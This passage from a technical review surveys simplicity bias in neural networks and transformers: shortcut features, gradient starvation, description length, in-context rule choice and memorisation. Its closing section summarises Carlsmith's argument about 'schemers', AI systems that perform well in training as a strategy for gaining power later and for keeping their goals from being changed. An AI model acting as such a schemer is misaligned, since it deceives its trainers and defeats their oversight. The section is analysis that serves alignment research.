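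Accuracy on ordinary test data cannot reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. After training, experimenters can therefore shuffle one feature's values among the test examples, so that the feature still looks normal but carries no information about the label. Accuracy falls to chance if the network relied on that feature and stays the same if the network did not use it. They can also test the network on examples where the two features point to different labels.

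### A perfect predictor that networks ignored

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) reported an early and extreme result in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Their artificial examples had 50 coordinates, each of which predicted the label perfectly by itself. Along one coordinate, a single cut separated the two classes. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cuts. They measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary.

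Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied only on the single-cut coordinate. Shuffling it reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 banded coordinates together left the networks' answers and the scores behind them essentially unchanged. The result was the same with 249 banded coordinates. But when Shah and colleagues removed the single-cut coordinate, networks reached 100% accuracy with the same number of training examples, so they were able to learn the bands.

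The same happened with images that had an MNIST digit in the top half and a CIFAR10 picture in the bottom half. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy from the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them scored 95.4% when given only vehicles. Relying on the digit also made the networks fragile. Making the same small change to the pixels of every image ruined one network's accuracy, and 99.3% of that change fell on the digit.

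In another data set, the simple coordinate carried no information for 10% of the examples, so predictions from it alone were right only 95% of the time. The other coordinates, now with seven bands each, were still perfect predictors. Fully connected networks still relied on the simple coordinate and got about 95% of the test answers right with every training setting Shah and colleagues tried. They scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training set, so they must have memorised most of the examples for which the simple coordinate carried no information.

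Shah and colleagues also proved that networks with one hidden layer behave this way on a simplified version of their data. Training puts nearly all the weight on the single-cut coordinate and hardly changes the weights on a coordinate with three bands. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because no general definition of a feature existed. They define features for networks with one hidden layer and establish the bias under that definition.

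### Gradient starvation

A network can ignore a feature that predicts the label perfectly if it learns an easier feature first. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the log loss of their predicted probabilities. With this loss, the gradient from each example is proportional to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong answer. Once an easy feature has made that probability small, little gradient remains to learn anything else.

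Take a linear model with two features that always agree with the label. The easy feature has size 1 and the hard one has size 0.1. Let z₁ and z₂ be the amounts that they contribute to the score for the right answer, and let p be the probability of the wrong one. Gradient descent with small steps gives

dz₁/dt = p, dz₂/dt = 0.01p, where p = 1 / (1 + e^(z₁ + z₂)).

The hard feature's rate is 0.01 because its size is a factor in both the gradient and the score. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Both contributions start at zero.

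| Training time | p, with both features | z₂, with both features | z₂, if the hard feature is alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.07 | 2.18 |

By time 1,000 the easy feature contributes 6.8 and the hard one 0.07, so the easy feature determines the answer whenever the two disagree. The hard feature's contribution keeps growing, but with the easy feature present it would not reach 2.18 until about time 10⁹⁵, which is far too long to matter in practice.

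With squared error, as in the eigenvalue theory, gradient descent learns each component at its own rate, regardless of the others. Here, however, the easy feature slows the hard one down. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) showed a related case, frequent features slowing the learning of rare ones, and coined the term "gradient starvation" for it. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) give a more general definition, under which one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. They prove that this happens between two overlapping features of unequal strength, for a network in the linear regime with weight decay.

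One illustration uses two classes of points in a plane. When the classes interlocked slightly, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both axes. After a small shift left a narrow gap between the classes that a straight line could pass through, the network used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

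Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's output, which stops the network from becoming very confident in any answer. This can help when the proportion of the features varies between examples. The penalty gives every example the same ideal score, and a feature that is strong in some examples and weak or misleading in others can't produce that score alone. It would not help in the two-feature example above, where both features appear in the same proportion in every example and the easy one always gets a hundred times as much of the gain.

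Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling by training networks to tell low digits from high ones in coloured MNIST images. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling. On images with colour but no digit, both networks scored 9.4%, because both had learned to follow the misleading colour. The decoupled network was much less confident in these predictions, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present. This supports the idea that the easy feature had limited learning of the other one, although they tuned the method on the test conditions, as other work on this task does.

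### Coloured digits and description length

Gradient starvation is most severe when the easy feature is always right. If it sometimes fails, the crossover rule predicts that a network with enough data should switch to a more complex feature that predicts better. Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with the task of deciding whether a digit is at least 5. Every image had up to three features:

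- Shape determines the label, except that the experimenters flip a chosen share of the labels.
- Colour depends on the label and on which of two environments the image belongs to. In one environment low digits are green and high digits red, and in the other the colours are reversed. If 75% of the images come from one environment, colour alone gives the right answer 75% of the time.
- The watermark is a column of 32 binary pixels at the right edge, taken from a bank of random patterns that belongs to the image's environment.

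A watermark reveals only the environment, so it doesn't help predict the label without colour. Together, the watermark and colour give the label exactly, even when the label is flipped, because the colour follows the flipped label. A network that uses both has to memorise which watermark patterns belong to which environment, so it will fail in a new environment with new patterns.

To predict when a network would switch from one feature to another, Marty and colleagues trained small networks on data in which they had shuffled everything except one feature. They measured each model's description length with prequential coding, then used the crossover rule to predict the switching point from the models' description lengths and their losses on the original data. Next, they trained new networks on the original data at many sample sizes and shuffled one feature at a time in the test images. They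 counted a switch when shuffling the new feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the old one.

In one set-up, colour was right 75% of the time, shape was always right, and there was no watermark. Networks trained on little data relied on colour, the simple shortcut, and those trained on more data relied on shape. In another set-up, the environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless, and 15% of the labels were flipped, so shape could be right at most 85% of the time. Each environment had 50 watermarks. Networks relied most on shape, the robust feature, at intermediate sample sizes. With more data, they shifted to using colour and watermark together.

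The switching point also moved in the expected direction when Marty and colleagues changed the task. Colour leaves a loss of 0.81 bits per image when it is right 75% of the time, and 0.47 when it is right 90% of the time. Switching to shape saves less in the second case, so by the crossover rule it should take about 1.7 times as many images. Similarly, shape leaves 0.61 bits per image when 15% of labels are flipped but only 0.29 when 5% are, so the network should stay with shape about twice as long before switching to the watermark. Larger banks of watermarks take more bits to describe and also delay the switch.

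Across all the configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, which is impressive for predictions made from networks trained on single features. Description length here is measured by prequential coding, which gives a short description to whatever the same kind of network learns from few examples. The result therefore shows that how quickly a network learns each feature alone predicts which one wins when they compete, but not that networks favour short programs. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because each estimate required training many of them from scratch.

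The predictions were less accurate about how the switch happens. The idealised learner chooses one model at a time, so it drops colour as soon as the shape model gives a shorter description. Real networks shifted gradually and used both features around the switching point. Marty and colleagues attribute this mismatch to their list of candidate models, none of which combined the features.

The crossover rule also clarifies the results of Shah and colleagues. If the simple feature is always right, a complex one saves nothing, so more data from the same source never favours a switch. In their noisy data set, the banded coordinates saved 1 bit on every tenth example, or 0.1 bits on average. Shah and colleagues considered their sample large enough because networks trained on the bands alone reached 100% accuracy, but in that setting the bands save a full bit per example. With the simple coordinate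 present, the switch might take roughly ten times as much data, so their experiment doesn't show that the networks would never learn to use the bands. However, the crossover rule doesn't account for the networks having memorised most of the undecided examples, which removes the gradient that would otherwise favour the bands.

### What remains of the losing feature

Researchers look for a feature that doesn't affect a trained network's answers by freezing the network and training a small classifier, called a decoder, to identify the feature from the network's internal activity. If the decoder succeeds, the feature may be unused but recoverable. If it fails, the network may never have formed the feature.

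Decoding results should be compared with those from an untrained network, which already passes on much of its input. Hermann and Lampinen used images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. From the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, a decoder could identify colour perfectly, and shape and texture well above chance. They then trained networks on data where two of these features both predicted the label perfectly. The feature that had been easier to decode before training always became much easier to decode than the other, with colour ahead of shape and shape ahead of texture. In some layers, training partly erased the other feature, making it harder to decode than in an untrained network even though it predicted the label perfectly.

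Their experiments with 32-bit strings gave a clearer case of a feature that never formed. The easy feature was a linear function of half the bits, and the hard one required an exclusive-or computation on the other half. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, but the networks relied more on the easy one even when it agreed only 80% of the time. With 256 training examples, the hard feature would save only about 65 bits, so a learner that minimised description length could make the same choice. A decoder could identify the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and more powerful nonlinear decoders did little better. Decoders could still recover the individual input bits with about 80% accuracy, so the network had retained information about the bits but had not combined them into the hard feature.

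Kirichenko and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion with photographs. In the Waterbirds data set, land birds and water birds appear on land or water backgrounds, and the background usually matches the bird. The researchers trained a 50-layer network on versions of the data set that differed in how often the background matched, then tested it on the original kind of image and on birds against plain grey. The table shows the network's accuracy, in per cent, on whichever group of images it classified least accurately.

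| Backgrounds that match in training | Test on original images | Test on grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

A network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds recognised the birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. Its score for a full image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird and the background, much as in the two-feature example, so a strong background could outweigh a correctly recognised bird. But the network had already trained on ImageNet and may have learned its bird features there.

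To avoid this problem, Kirichenko and colleagues trained smaller networks from scratch on two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half showed a zero or a one. The bottom half showed a seven or a nine, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, and it always determined the label. When the top half also matched the label in every training image, the networks scored 0% on images whose halves disagreed. Decoders could still identify the bottom half with high accuracy when it was a digit or a piece of clothing, but were much less successful with cars and trucks. The digit and clothing results come close to a clear case of an unused pattern, since the networks contained the bottom feature but always followed the simpler top one when the two disagreed.

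One likely reason that clothing survives and vehicles do not is that both halves of the image share the network's filters. Filters that detect strokes in the top digit would also respond to another digit or to the outline of a coat, whereas telling cars from trucks in colour photographs needs filters that the digits do not require. The hard feature in Hermann and Lampinen's bit strings was more like the vehicles, because nothing useful for the easy feature helped to compute it.

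The result changed when the top half was wrong in only 1% of the training images. Decoders could then recover all three kinds of bottom half almost as well as a network trained on the bottom halves alone could classify them. The network's loss on these counterexamples stays large as long as it relies on the top half, so they continue to supply a gradient for learning the bottom half. Across these experiments, the complex feature was most likely to be lost when the simple one always predicted the label and the two shared little computation.

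A network can also compute a feature while representing it only weakly. Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to output several features, so that the networks had to learn all of them. The networks' internal activity was still strongly biased towards or away from features according to complexity, learning order, frequency in the data and position in the output. Hermann and Lampinen had earlier found that the internal activity of a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature closely resembled that of a network trained only on the easy one. A researcher who looks only at the largest patterns of activity could therefore conclude that a hard feature is missing when the network computes it correctly.

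Learning order explains part of this bias. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between the features but did not close it. The paper suggests that a network has essentially one natural way to represent a linear feature but several ways to represent a nonlinear one. It also reports that Fel and colleagues saw similar biases in larger models trained on more natural images, in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024). They extracted a large dictionary of features from a vision model, grouped them into 150 clusters and scored their complexity.

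### What the remedies show about the cause

If a network has formed the core feature but gives it too little weight, retraining the output layer should be enough to correct the weighting. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this idea by keeping the other layers of a trained network fixed and fitting a new last layer on a small data set in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label. The table compares the result with group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group and requires a group label for every training example. The figures are again percentage accuracy on the worst group.

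| Task | Spurious feature | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| Blond hair or not | gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| Whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another | words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| Toxic comment or not | mention of a social group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

On these tasks, most of the damage from shortcuts came from the weights in the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues cite later work by Izmailov and colleagues, who found that ordinary training produces features about as good as those from specialised methods. But all the networks in the table had first trained on large general collections of images or text, so the result may not hold for a network that learns only from the biased data.

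Retraining only the last layer has limits in large networks. When an object's texture and shape suggest different classes, people usually classify it by shape, but a standard network trained on ImageNet did so in only 21.4% of cases. Fitting a new last layer to images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Most of the increase therefore required new or much stronger features in the earlier layers.

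Ensembles can test whether a network misses the complex feature by chance. If each training run settled on a different feature, averaging the networks' predictions would combine those features. Shah and colleagues found that ordinary ensembles still ignored every complex feature in their data. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, did not help either. The failure is systematic, so an ensemble can help only if something pushes its networks to learn different features.

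Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, applied such pressure by training in rounds with projected gradient descent, which is meant to make later rounds learn what earlier ones missed. On two-part images, decoders found much more information about the CIFAR10 half in networks from late rounds than in those from early ones. The same architecture could therefore learn a feature that ordinary training had left weak. In more realistic tests, ensembles of these networks did no better on out-of-distribution data than ensembles of independently trained networks. Another method, which measures diversity by which examples a network treats as similar, gave a substantial improvement for images but none for language models. Optimising for diversity alone doesn't favour useful complex features over useless ones, which may be why the gains are so uneven.

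More varied data address the cause directly by making the shortcut fail during training. One mismatched image in a hundred was enough for the vehicle feature to form, and making colour less reliable led the networks of Marty and colleagues to switch to shape sooner. But a network can form a feature without relying on it. With 5% of the backgrounds mismatched, the Waterbirds network recognised birds well on grey backgrounds but still misclassified a quarter of the images in its worst group. A network may need only a few counterexamples to form the core feature but many more to rely on it.

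Pretraining can make the complex feature easier to learn. Marty and colleagues argue that a network that has already learned the relevant structure needs fewer additional bits to describe the robust rule, so it should switch to that rule at a smaller sample size. They did not test this. The partial success of training the hard feature first supports their argument, and so does the Waterbirds network's knowledge of birds, if that came from ImageNet. Pretraining may also make the complex feature harder to learn. Hermann and Lampinen warn that a network can suppress a feature during pretraining because it was not needed for the original task, and must then recover it from what traces remain if a later task depends on it.

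## Studies of transformers and large language models

Most of the experiments so far used small networks trained on images or artificial data. Language models are transformers with far more weights and training data. Researchers look for a simplicity bias in these models by training small transformers on artificial tasks, where they know how complex each rule is, and by measuring what models trained on ordinary text have learned.

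### A bias towards low sensitivity

Dividing a rule's average sensitivity by its number of inputs gives the share of single-input flips that change the answer. This share can be compared across rules with different numbers of inputs. It is about 50% for a rule with random answers.

| Rule | Share for 31 bits | Share for 301 bits |
|---|---|---|
| parity of all the bits | 100% | 100% |
| majority of all the bits | 14% | 5% |
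| parity of four particular bits | 13% | 1.3% |
| the first bit | 3% | 0.3% |

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a memory. With every weight drawn at random between −10 and 10, the transformers mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity, much lower than those of the LSTMs. With the smaller random weights that practitioners use, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower.

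They then trained both kinds of network on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Sensitivity rose in both during training, but by the time they had fitted every label, the transformers had learned less sensitive functions than the LSTMs.

LSTMs and transformers also had difficulty with different rules. Given 30,000 strings of 40 bits, LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 bits, but transformers did not. When the label was the parity of only four bits, the transformers generalised well, while the LSTMs fitted the training strings but scored about 50% on new ones. The transformers still learned the four-bit rule perfectly when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong, although some began to memorise the wrong labels if training continued long enough.

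Bhattamishra and colleagues do not claim that low sensitivity explains the success on four-bit parity, and it can't be the whole explanation. Transformers failed on the parity of five bits out of 100, although an even smaller share of bit flips change the output of that rule. They also had no advantage on similar tasks with strings of varying length, and did not end up with lower sensitivity than LSTMs on two standard sentiment datasets.

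### Why long parities are fragile

The theory of gradient descent explains why parities are hard to find. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) identify another difficulty, specific to transformers. Each position in a transformer takes a weighted average of information from the others, so one bit among n usually changes the result by only about 1/n. For example, a string of 300 bits has an average of 0.500 if it contains 150 ones and 0.503 if it contains 151, but the two strings have opposite parities.

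The network therefore has to amplify tiny differences. Layer normalisation, a step that rescales the activity at each position to a standard size, can do this by dividing by a very small number. But this also amplifies the effect of small errors in the weights.

To make this precise, let T(x) be the network's answer, +1 or −1, and let T′(x) be its output after a small random change to the weights. The sharpness of the solution is

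average of (T′(x) − T(x))² over inputs and random changes.

Hahn and Rofin prove that, for networks much wider than they are deep, sharpness on very long inputs is at least about the function's average sensitivity divided by the input length, however small the change to the weights. For parity this lower bound is 1, the same error as a network that always outputs 0, midway between the two answers. For majority and the first bit, the bound approaches 0.

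In transformers trained on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, the sharpness of the parity solutions rose with input length. Solutions for majority, the first bit and the mean were orders of magnitude less sharp, and their sharpness barely rose. During training on the parity of 25 bits, the loss dropped suddenly just as sharpness jumped.

The same bias affects how transformers generalise to inputs they were not trained on. Hahn and Rofin created random rules on ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. The learned functions were less sensitive than the true rules, especially with the smaller training sets. Hahn and Rofin also trained new transformers on all 1,024 strings, and those trained on a learned function's outputs had flatter solutions than those trained on the true rule's outputs.

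Depending on its type, a transformer may be unable to compute parity on long inputs or may only fail to learn it. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) recounts a proof that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute parity at every length if each attention head attends to only one position. Ordinary attention averages over many positions, and Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed weights by hand that let such a transformer compute parity. They could not get gradient descent to find a solution like this.

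The difficulty largely disappears if the model can write down intermediate results. If it records the running parity after every bit, each new entry depends only on the previous entry and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness stayed low with this method even for strings of about 300 bits. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) points out that writing out steps helps on parity even though transformers can represent the rule without them. The low-sensitivity bias therefore mainly limits what a transformer learns to answer in a single pass. The theorem covers only very long inputs and transformers that see the whole input at once, whereas GPT models read from left to right. It also describes the solutions rather than how training reaches them.

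### Inferring a rule from the prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to infer a rule from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. The learner here is the trained model, whose simplicity bias could differ from that of the training process that produced it.

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, connect in-context learning to prequential coding. A language model's training loss on a sequence is the sum of its log losses on successive tokens, so it equals the sequence's prequential code length with the model as the learner. Training on many tasks therefore favours a model that needs few examples to learn each new rule.

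To test how much this objective matters, they trained pairs of transformers with the same architecture. The first predicted the label of a new example from those in the prompt, as usual. The second had to reproduce the label of an example already in the prompt, which rewards fitting the data but not generalising from them. A narrow bottleneck inside the network prevented it from just looking up the label. On straight lines, sums of sine waves and the code-breaking game Mastermind, the first had lower error with short prompts, but the difference vanished with long ones. When the models had to express their inferred rule as a polynomial, the second used unnecessary high powers after 15 examples, while the first stayed closer to the true curve.

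More data did not always enable a transformer to learn a complex rule in context. In a version of Mastermind, the learner must infer a hidden eight-digit code from scored guesses. Given many guesses, a network trained on them by gradient descent did better than a transformer that read them in its prompt. GPT-4 did worse than both, with a higher loss than a baseline that ignored the guesses and predicted each score according to its frequency in the prompt. In-context learning has only one pass through a fixed number of layers, so it can miss a pattern that gradient descent learns from the same examples.

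### Two rules that both fit

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, tested more directly whether a model chooses the simpler of two adequate rules. They trained transformers on sequences from Markov chains. The probability of each symbol depends on the previous symbol in a chain of order 1, and on the previous three in a chain of order 3. A chain of order 3 can match any chain of order 1 exactly if its probabilities depend only on the most recent symbol. Each training sequence came from a new random chain. Half the chains were of order 1 and half of order 3.

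After training, the model's predictions on a new order-1 sequence matched statistics of pairs of symbols, and on an order-3 sequence they matched statistics of groups of four. It did not use the more flexible rule for everything. Deora and colleagues explain this with the Bayesian penalty of ½ ln n per parameter, which for a chain of order s over V symbols is

penalty in nats = ½ Vˢ (V − 1) ln T,

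where T is the length of the sequence. With three symbols and a length of 300, the penalty is 17 nats for order 1 and 154 for order 3. The order-3 explanation must therefore fit better by about 0.46 nats per symbol to win, and by less per symbol in a longer sequence.

They found the same preference in linear regression. Half of the training tasks used all the inputs, and the rest used only the first half. Given 15 examples with 20 inputs each, for instance, a rule that uses only the first ten inputs can exactly fit a task that depends only on those ten, but so can many rules that use all 20. The model's predictions were closer to those of the ten-input rule.

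But the preference came from the training tasks. When Deora and colleagues trained a model only on order-3 chains, it used order-3 statistics even for order-1 sequences. The regression result also disappeared when every training task used all the inputs. A model trained on orders 1 and 3 could not adapt to order 4 and kept predicting from the last three symbols. Such a model has learned a prior over the kinds of rule in its training data, and it may be unable to use a kind that was missing, even when the prompt clearly calls for it.

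Their test of GPT-4 is harder to interpret. Each prompt contained strings of five to seven bits, with labels that matched both the first bit and the majority of three particular bits. Over 50 prompts, GPT-4 tended to follow the first bit when the two rules disagreed on the next string, but it agreed more with the majority rule when only that rule fitted the examples. The first bit is the simpler rule by most measures, but copying an item is also much more common in text than taking a majority of selected positions. Since training only on complex tasks removed the preference for simpler rules in small transformers, GPT-4 may just have chosen the more familiar rule.

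### From a general rule to memorised tasks

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana et al., 2025) studies how a model's choice between two strategies changes during training. In one setting, there are D urns, each with its own mixture of coloured balls, and every training sequence is a series of draws from one urn. The model can memorise the contents of all D urns and work out which one it is seeing, or it can predict from the counts of the colours drawn so far. Memorising gives lower loss on the training urns but takes a longer description, which grows with D. Counting also works for new urns.

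With a moderate number of urns, the transformers first behaved as if they were counting and later as if they had memorised the urns. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted the balance between the strategies from

log odds of memorising = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 (K_Mᵝ − K_Gᵝ).

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's loss is. They estimated K_M and K_G, the description lengths of the memorising and counting strategies, by compressing the code and data for each. They fitted only α, β and γ. Across variations in network width, prompt length and task size, the predictions closely matched the transformers' outputs, with an average rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns, an R² of 0.97 for linear regression and 92% agreement for a classification task.

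The formula has the same structure as the crossover rule, except that evidence grows more slowly than the number of training steps. If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the time before memorising took over. With enough urns, memorising may not take over in any practical amount of training. Wider networks had a smaller β, meaning a weaker penalty on complexity, and they memorised more.

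This is some of the best evidence that transformers trade fit against complexity, but it does not establish program length as the right measure of complexity. The memorising strategy's description grows with the number of urns, and another measure that grew in a similar way might explain the result equally well.

The order is the reverse of that in grokking. One likely reason is that counting improves predictions immediately, even from a few draws, whereas partial knowledge of modular addition does not help. Memorising all the urns also keeps lowering the loss after the model has learned to count, so further training displaces the simpler strategy.

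### Order of learning in pretraining

Belrose and colleagues found that Pythia models learn the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens early in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text. Bhattamishra and colleagues likewise found that their networks' sensitivity rose during training on sentiment data.

Some abilities appear more suddenly. An induction head is an attention component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For example, after "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once, a second "Ada" makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace". Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) recount in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that Olsson and colleagues found such heads in models of different sizes and saw them emerge in a discrete transition during training. Yet the average loss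 of language models falls smoothly, as a power law in model size or the amount of training data.

Michaud and colleagues reconcile these observations by supposing that a model's knowledge consists of many separate pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small algorithm, and a model either has it or does not. Training acquires them in order of how much they reduce the loss, which in the basic version depends only on how often they are useful. If the kth most useful quantum helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)), a model that has learned the first n has

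loss above the floor ∝ Σ k^(−(α+1)) over all k > n, which is roughly proportional to n^(−α).

The floor is the loss that would remain if the model had learned every quantum. The rest comes from quanta it has not learned. With α = 0.1, learning ten times as many quanta reduces the loss above the floor by 21%, since 10^(−0.1) = 0.79. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 1,000 times as many. Each new quantum helps so rarely that a model can miss most quanta and still predict typical text well.

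Michaud and colleagues relate quanta to model size by assuming that every quantum takes up the same number of weights. They relate quanta to data by assuming that each one needs the same number of relevant examples. A larger model or more data would add patterns that the current model has not learned.

They built an artificial data set with these properties. Each of its 500 subtasks was to compute the parity of a different set of three bits out of 100, and extra bits indicated which subtask applied. The most common subtask was about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest. The rarest would appear less than once on average in ten thousand training examples and about 290 times in five million. Networks learned individual subtasks abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

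The quanta model fits real text less well. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about ten million tokens. The average loss of the six smallest models fell as the number of weights to the power −0.083, but the largest model did not fit this trend. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, as it would if a single quantum were responsible, but on most it fell at several sizes. The quanta model can account for this by letting several quanta contribute to a prediction, but that makes its claim that learning is discrete much harder to test.

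Other theories produce similar power laws. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantisation model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence that networks learn skills in a strict sequence.

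### Limited room for facts

Most facts have to be stored one by one, unlike general rules, which each cover many examples. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on artificial facts, each with three parts, such as a country, the word "capital" and the name of a city. They conclude that a model can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter is rounded to 8 bits. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

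Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate counts facts that the model can retrieve and use flexibly, while this one counts all the information a model holds about its particular training data beyond what it knows about the process that generated them. Morris and colleagues measured the limit with uniformly random data, where there is nothing general to learn. A model could easily store more bits of raw data than of usable facts, so the two figures need not conflict.

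Morris and colleagues also trained models on increasingly large sets of ordinary text. The models memorised until their capacity was full, after which memorisation of the particular data fell and the models began to generalise. This resembles the break-even point in grokking, where a general rule takes less capacity than storing more examples separately. No general rule can replace an isolated fact, so a model that runs out of capacity will lack some of these facts.

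Capacity also depends on how long the model trains. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. A model can therefore have room to store a fact but fail to learn it because the fact was not repeated enough in training.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how often models reproduced passages from their training data word for word. This rate rose with the logarithm of both the model's capacity and the number of times a passage occurred in the data.

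### Rare is not the same as complex

Suppose that storing someone's date of birth takes 35 bits, 20 to pick out the person from a million others and 15 for the date, and that knowing it saves 15 bits at each mention. By the crossover rule, the fact is worth storing if the training text mentions it at least three times. A learner that minimises description length leaves it out if the text mentions it only once. A grammatical rule with many exceptions might take 20,000 bits to store and save only half a bit per use, but if the text uses it ten million times, it saves 5 million bits, so the learner stores it even though it is much more complex than the date.

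Controlled experiments can separate the effects of frequency and complexity. The subtasks in Michaud and colleagues' data set were all three-bit parities and so equally complex, which means that differences in frequency explain the order in which networks learned them. Deora and colleagues varied the proportion of order-1 sequences in training from 10% to 90%. The transformer learned the order-1 statistics even when those sequences were rare. When the order-3 sequences were rare, it took longer to learn their statistics or continued to treat them much like order-1 sequences. Complexity therefore affected learning even when the two kinds of sequence were equally rare. Larger batches, which contained more order-3 sequences per step, partly offset the problem, which suggests that the transformer could learn the complex rule but had not yet done so.

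It is hard to tell from a finished language model whether it learned frequent patterns first or simple ones first. Common patterns in text are often simple too, so the two orders may be nearly the same. Researchers also rarely know how often a particular pattern occurred in a commercial model's training data, and they have no agreed measure of a pattern's complexity.

A model may also give a wrong answer despite having learned the pattern. Carlini and colleagues found that models reproduced more of their training text when the prompt included more of the preceding passage. A short question can therefore fail to elicit something that a longer prompt would.

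## Arguments from simplicity to the goals of AI systems

Training data can fit several goals, just as they can fit several rules. Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it numerical rewards for what it does. Suppose a system earns one point for every gold coin it collects. A system that pursues gold coins would score well, and so would one that pursues something that always accompanies gold coins in training. A system with an unrelated goal might also collect coins, if a high score in training helped it to achieve that goal later. If all of these systems earn the same reward, which one training produces must depend on the learner's prior.

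When two goals lead to identical behaviour in training, they fit the data equally well. By the crossover rule, the goal with the smaller prior would therefore remain less probable even after more training of the same kind.

### Counting the goals that fit

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether training might produce what Carlsmith calls a schemer, a system that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. A schemer must understand its own training process and have a goal that extends beyond the current episode. Good performance must also be a useful way to pursue that goal, for instance because it prevents further training from changing the goal. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed system that understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than people, and was trained with standard methods.

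He compares four kinds of system that would earn a high reward:

| Kind of system | What it pursues in the coin example |
|---|---|
| Training saint | gold coins during the episode |
| Misgeneralised system | something that closely tracks gold coins in training |
| Reward seeker | the reward itself during the episode |
| Schemer | paperclips, staples, happiness or almost anything else, over all time |

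Unlike non-schemers, schemers can do well in training with almost any long-term goal, so more possible schemers than non-schemers would do well. On this argument, training should produce a schemer, other things being equal.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not endorse its last step, which treats every individual system as equally likely. He compares this to predicting where Bob will eat by counting restaurants. Even if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, the count is a poor guide if Bob prefers Mexican food.

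Even if schemer-like goals vastly outnumber other goals, training might easily overcome the imbalance. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal that is not schemer-like. If each gradient step at least halves the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel this imbalance, and a large training run may have more than a million. But no number of steps can favour non-schemers unless the two kinds of system differ in something that affects training, such as their reward or the computation they need.

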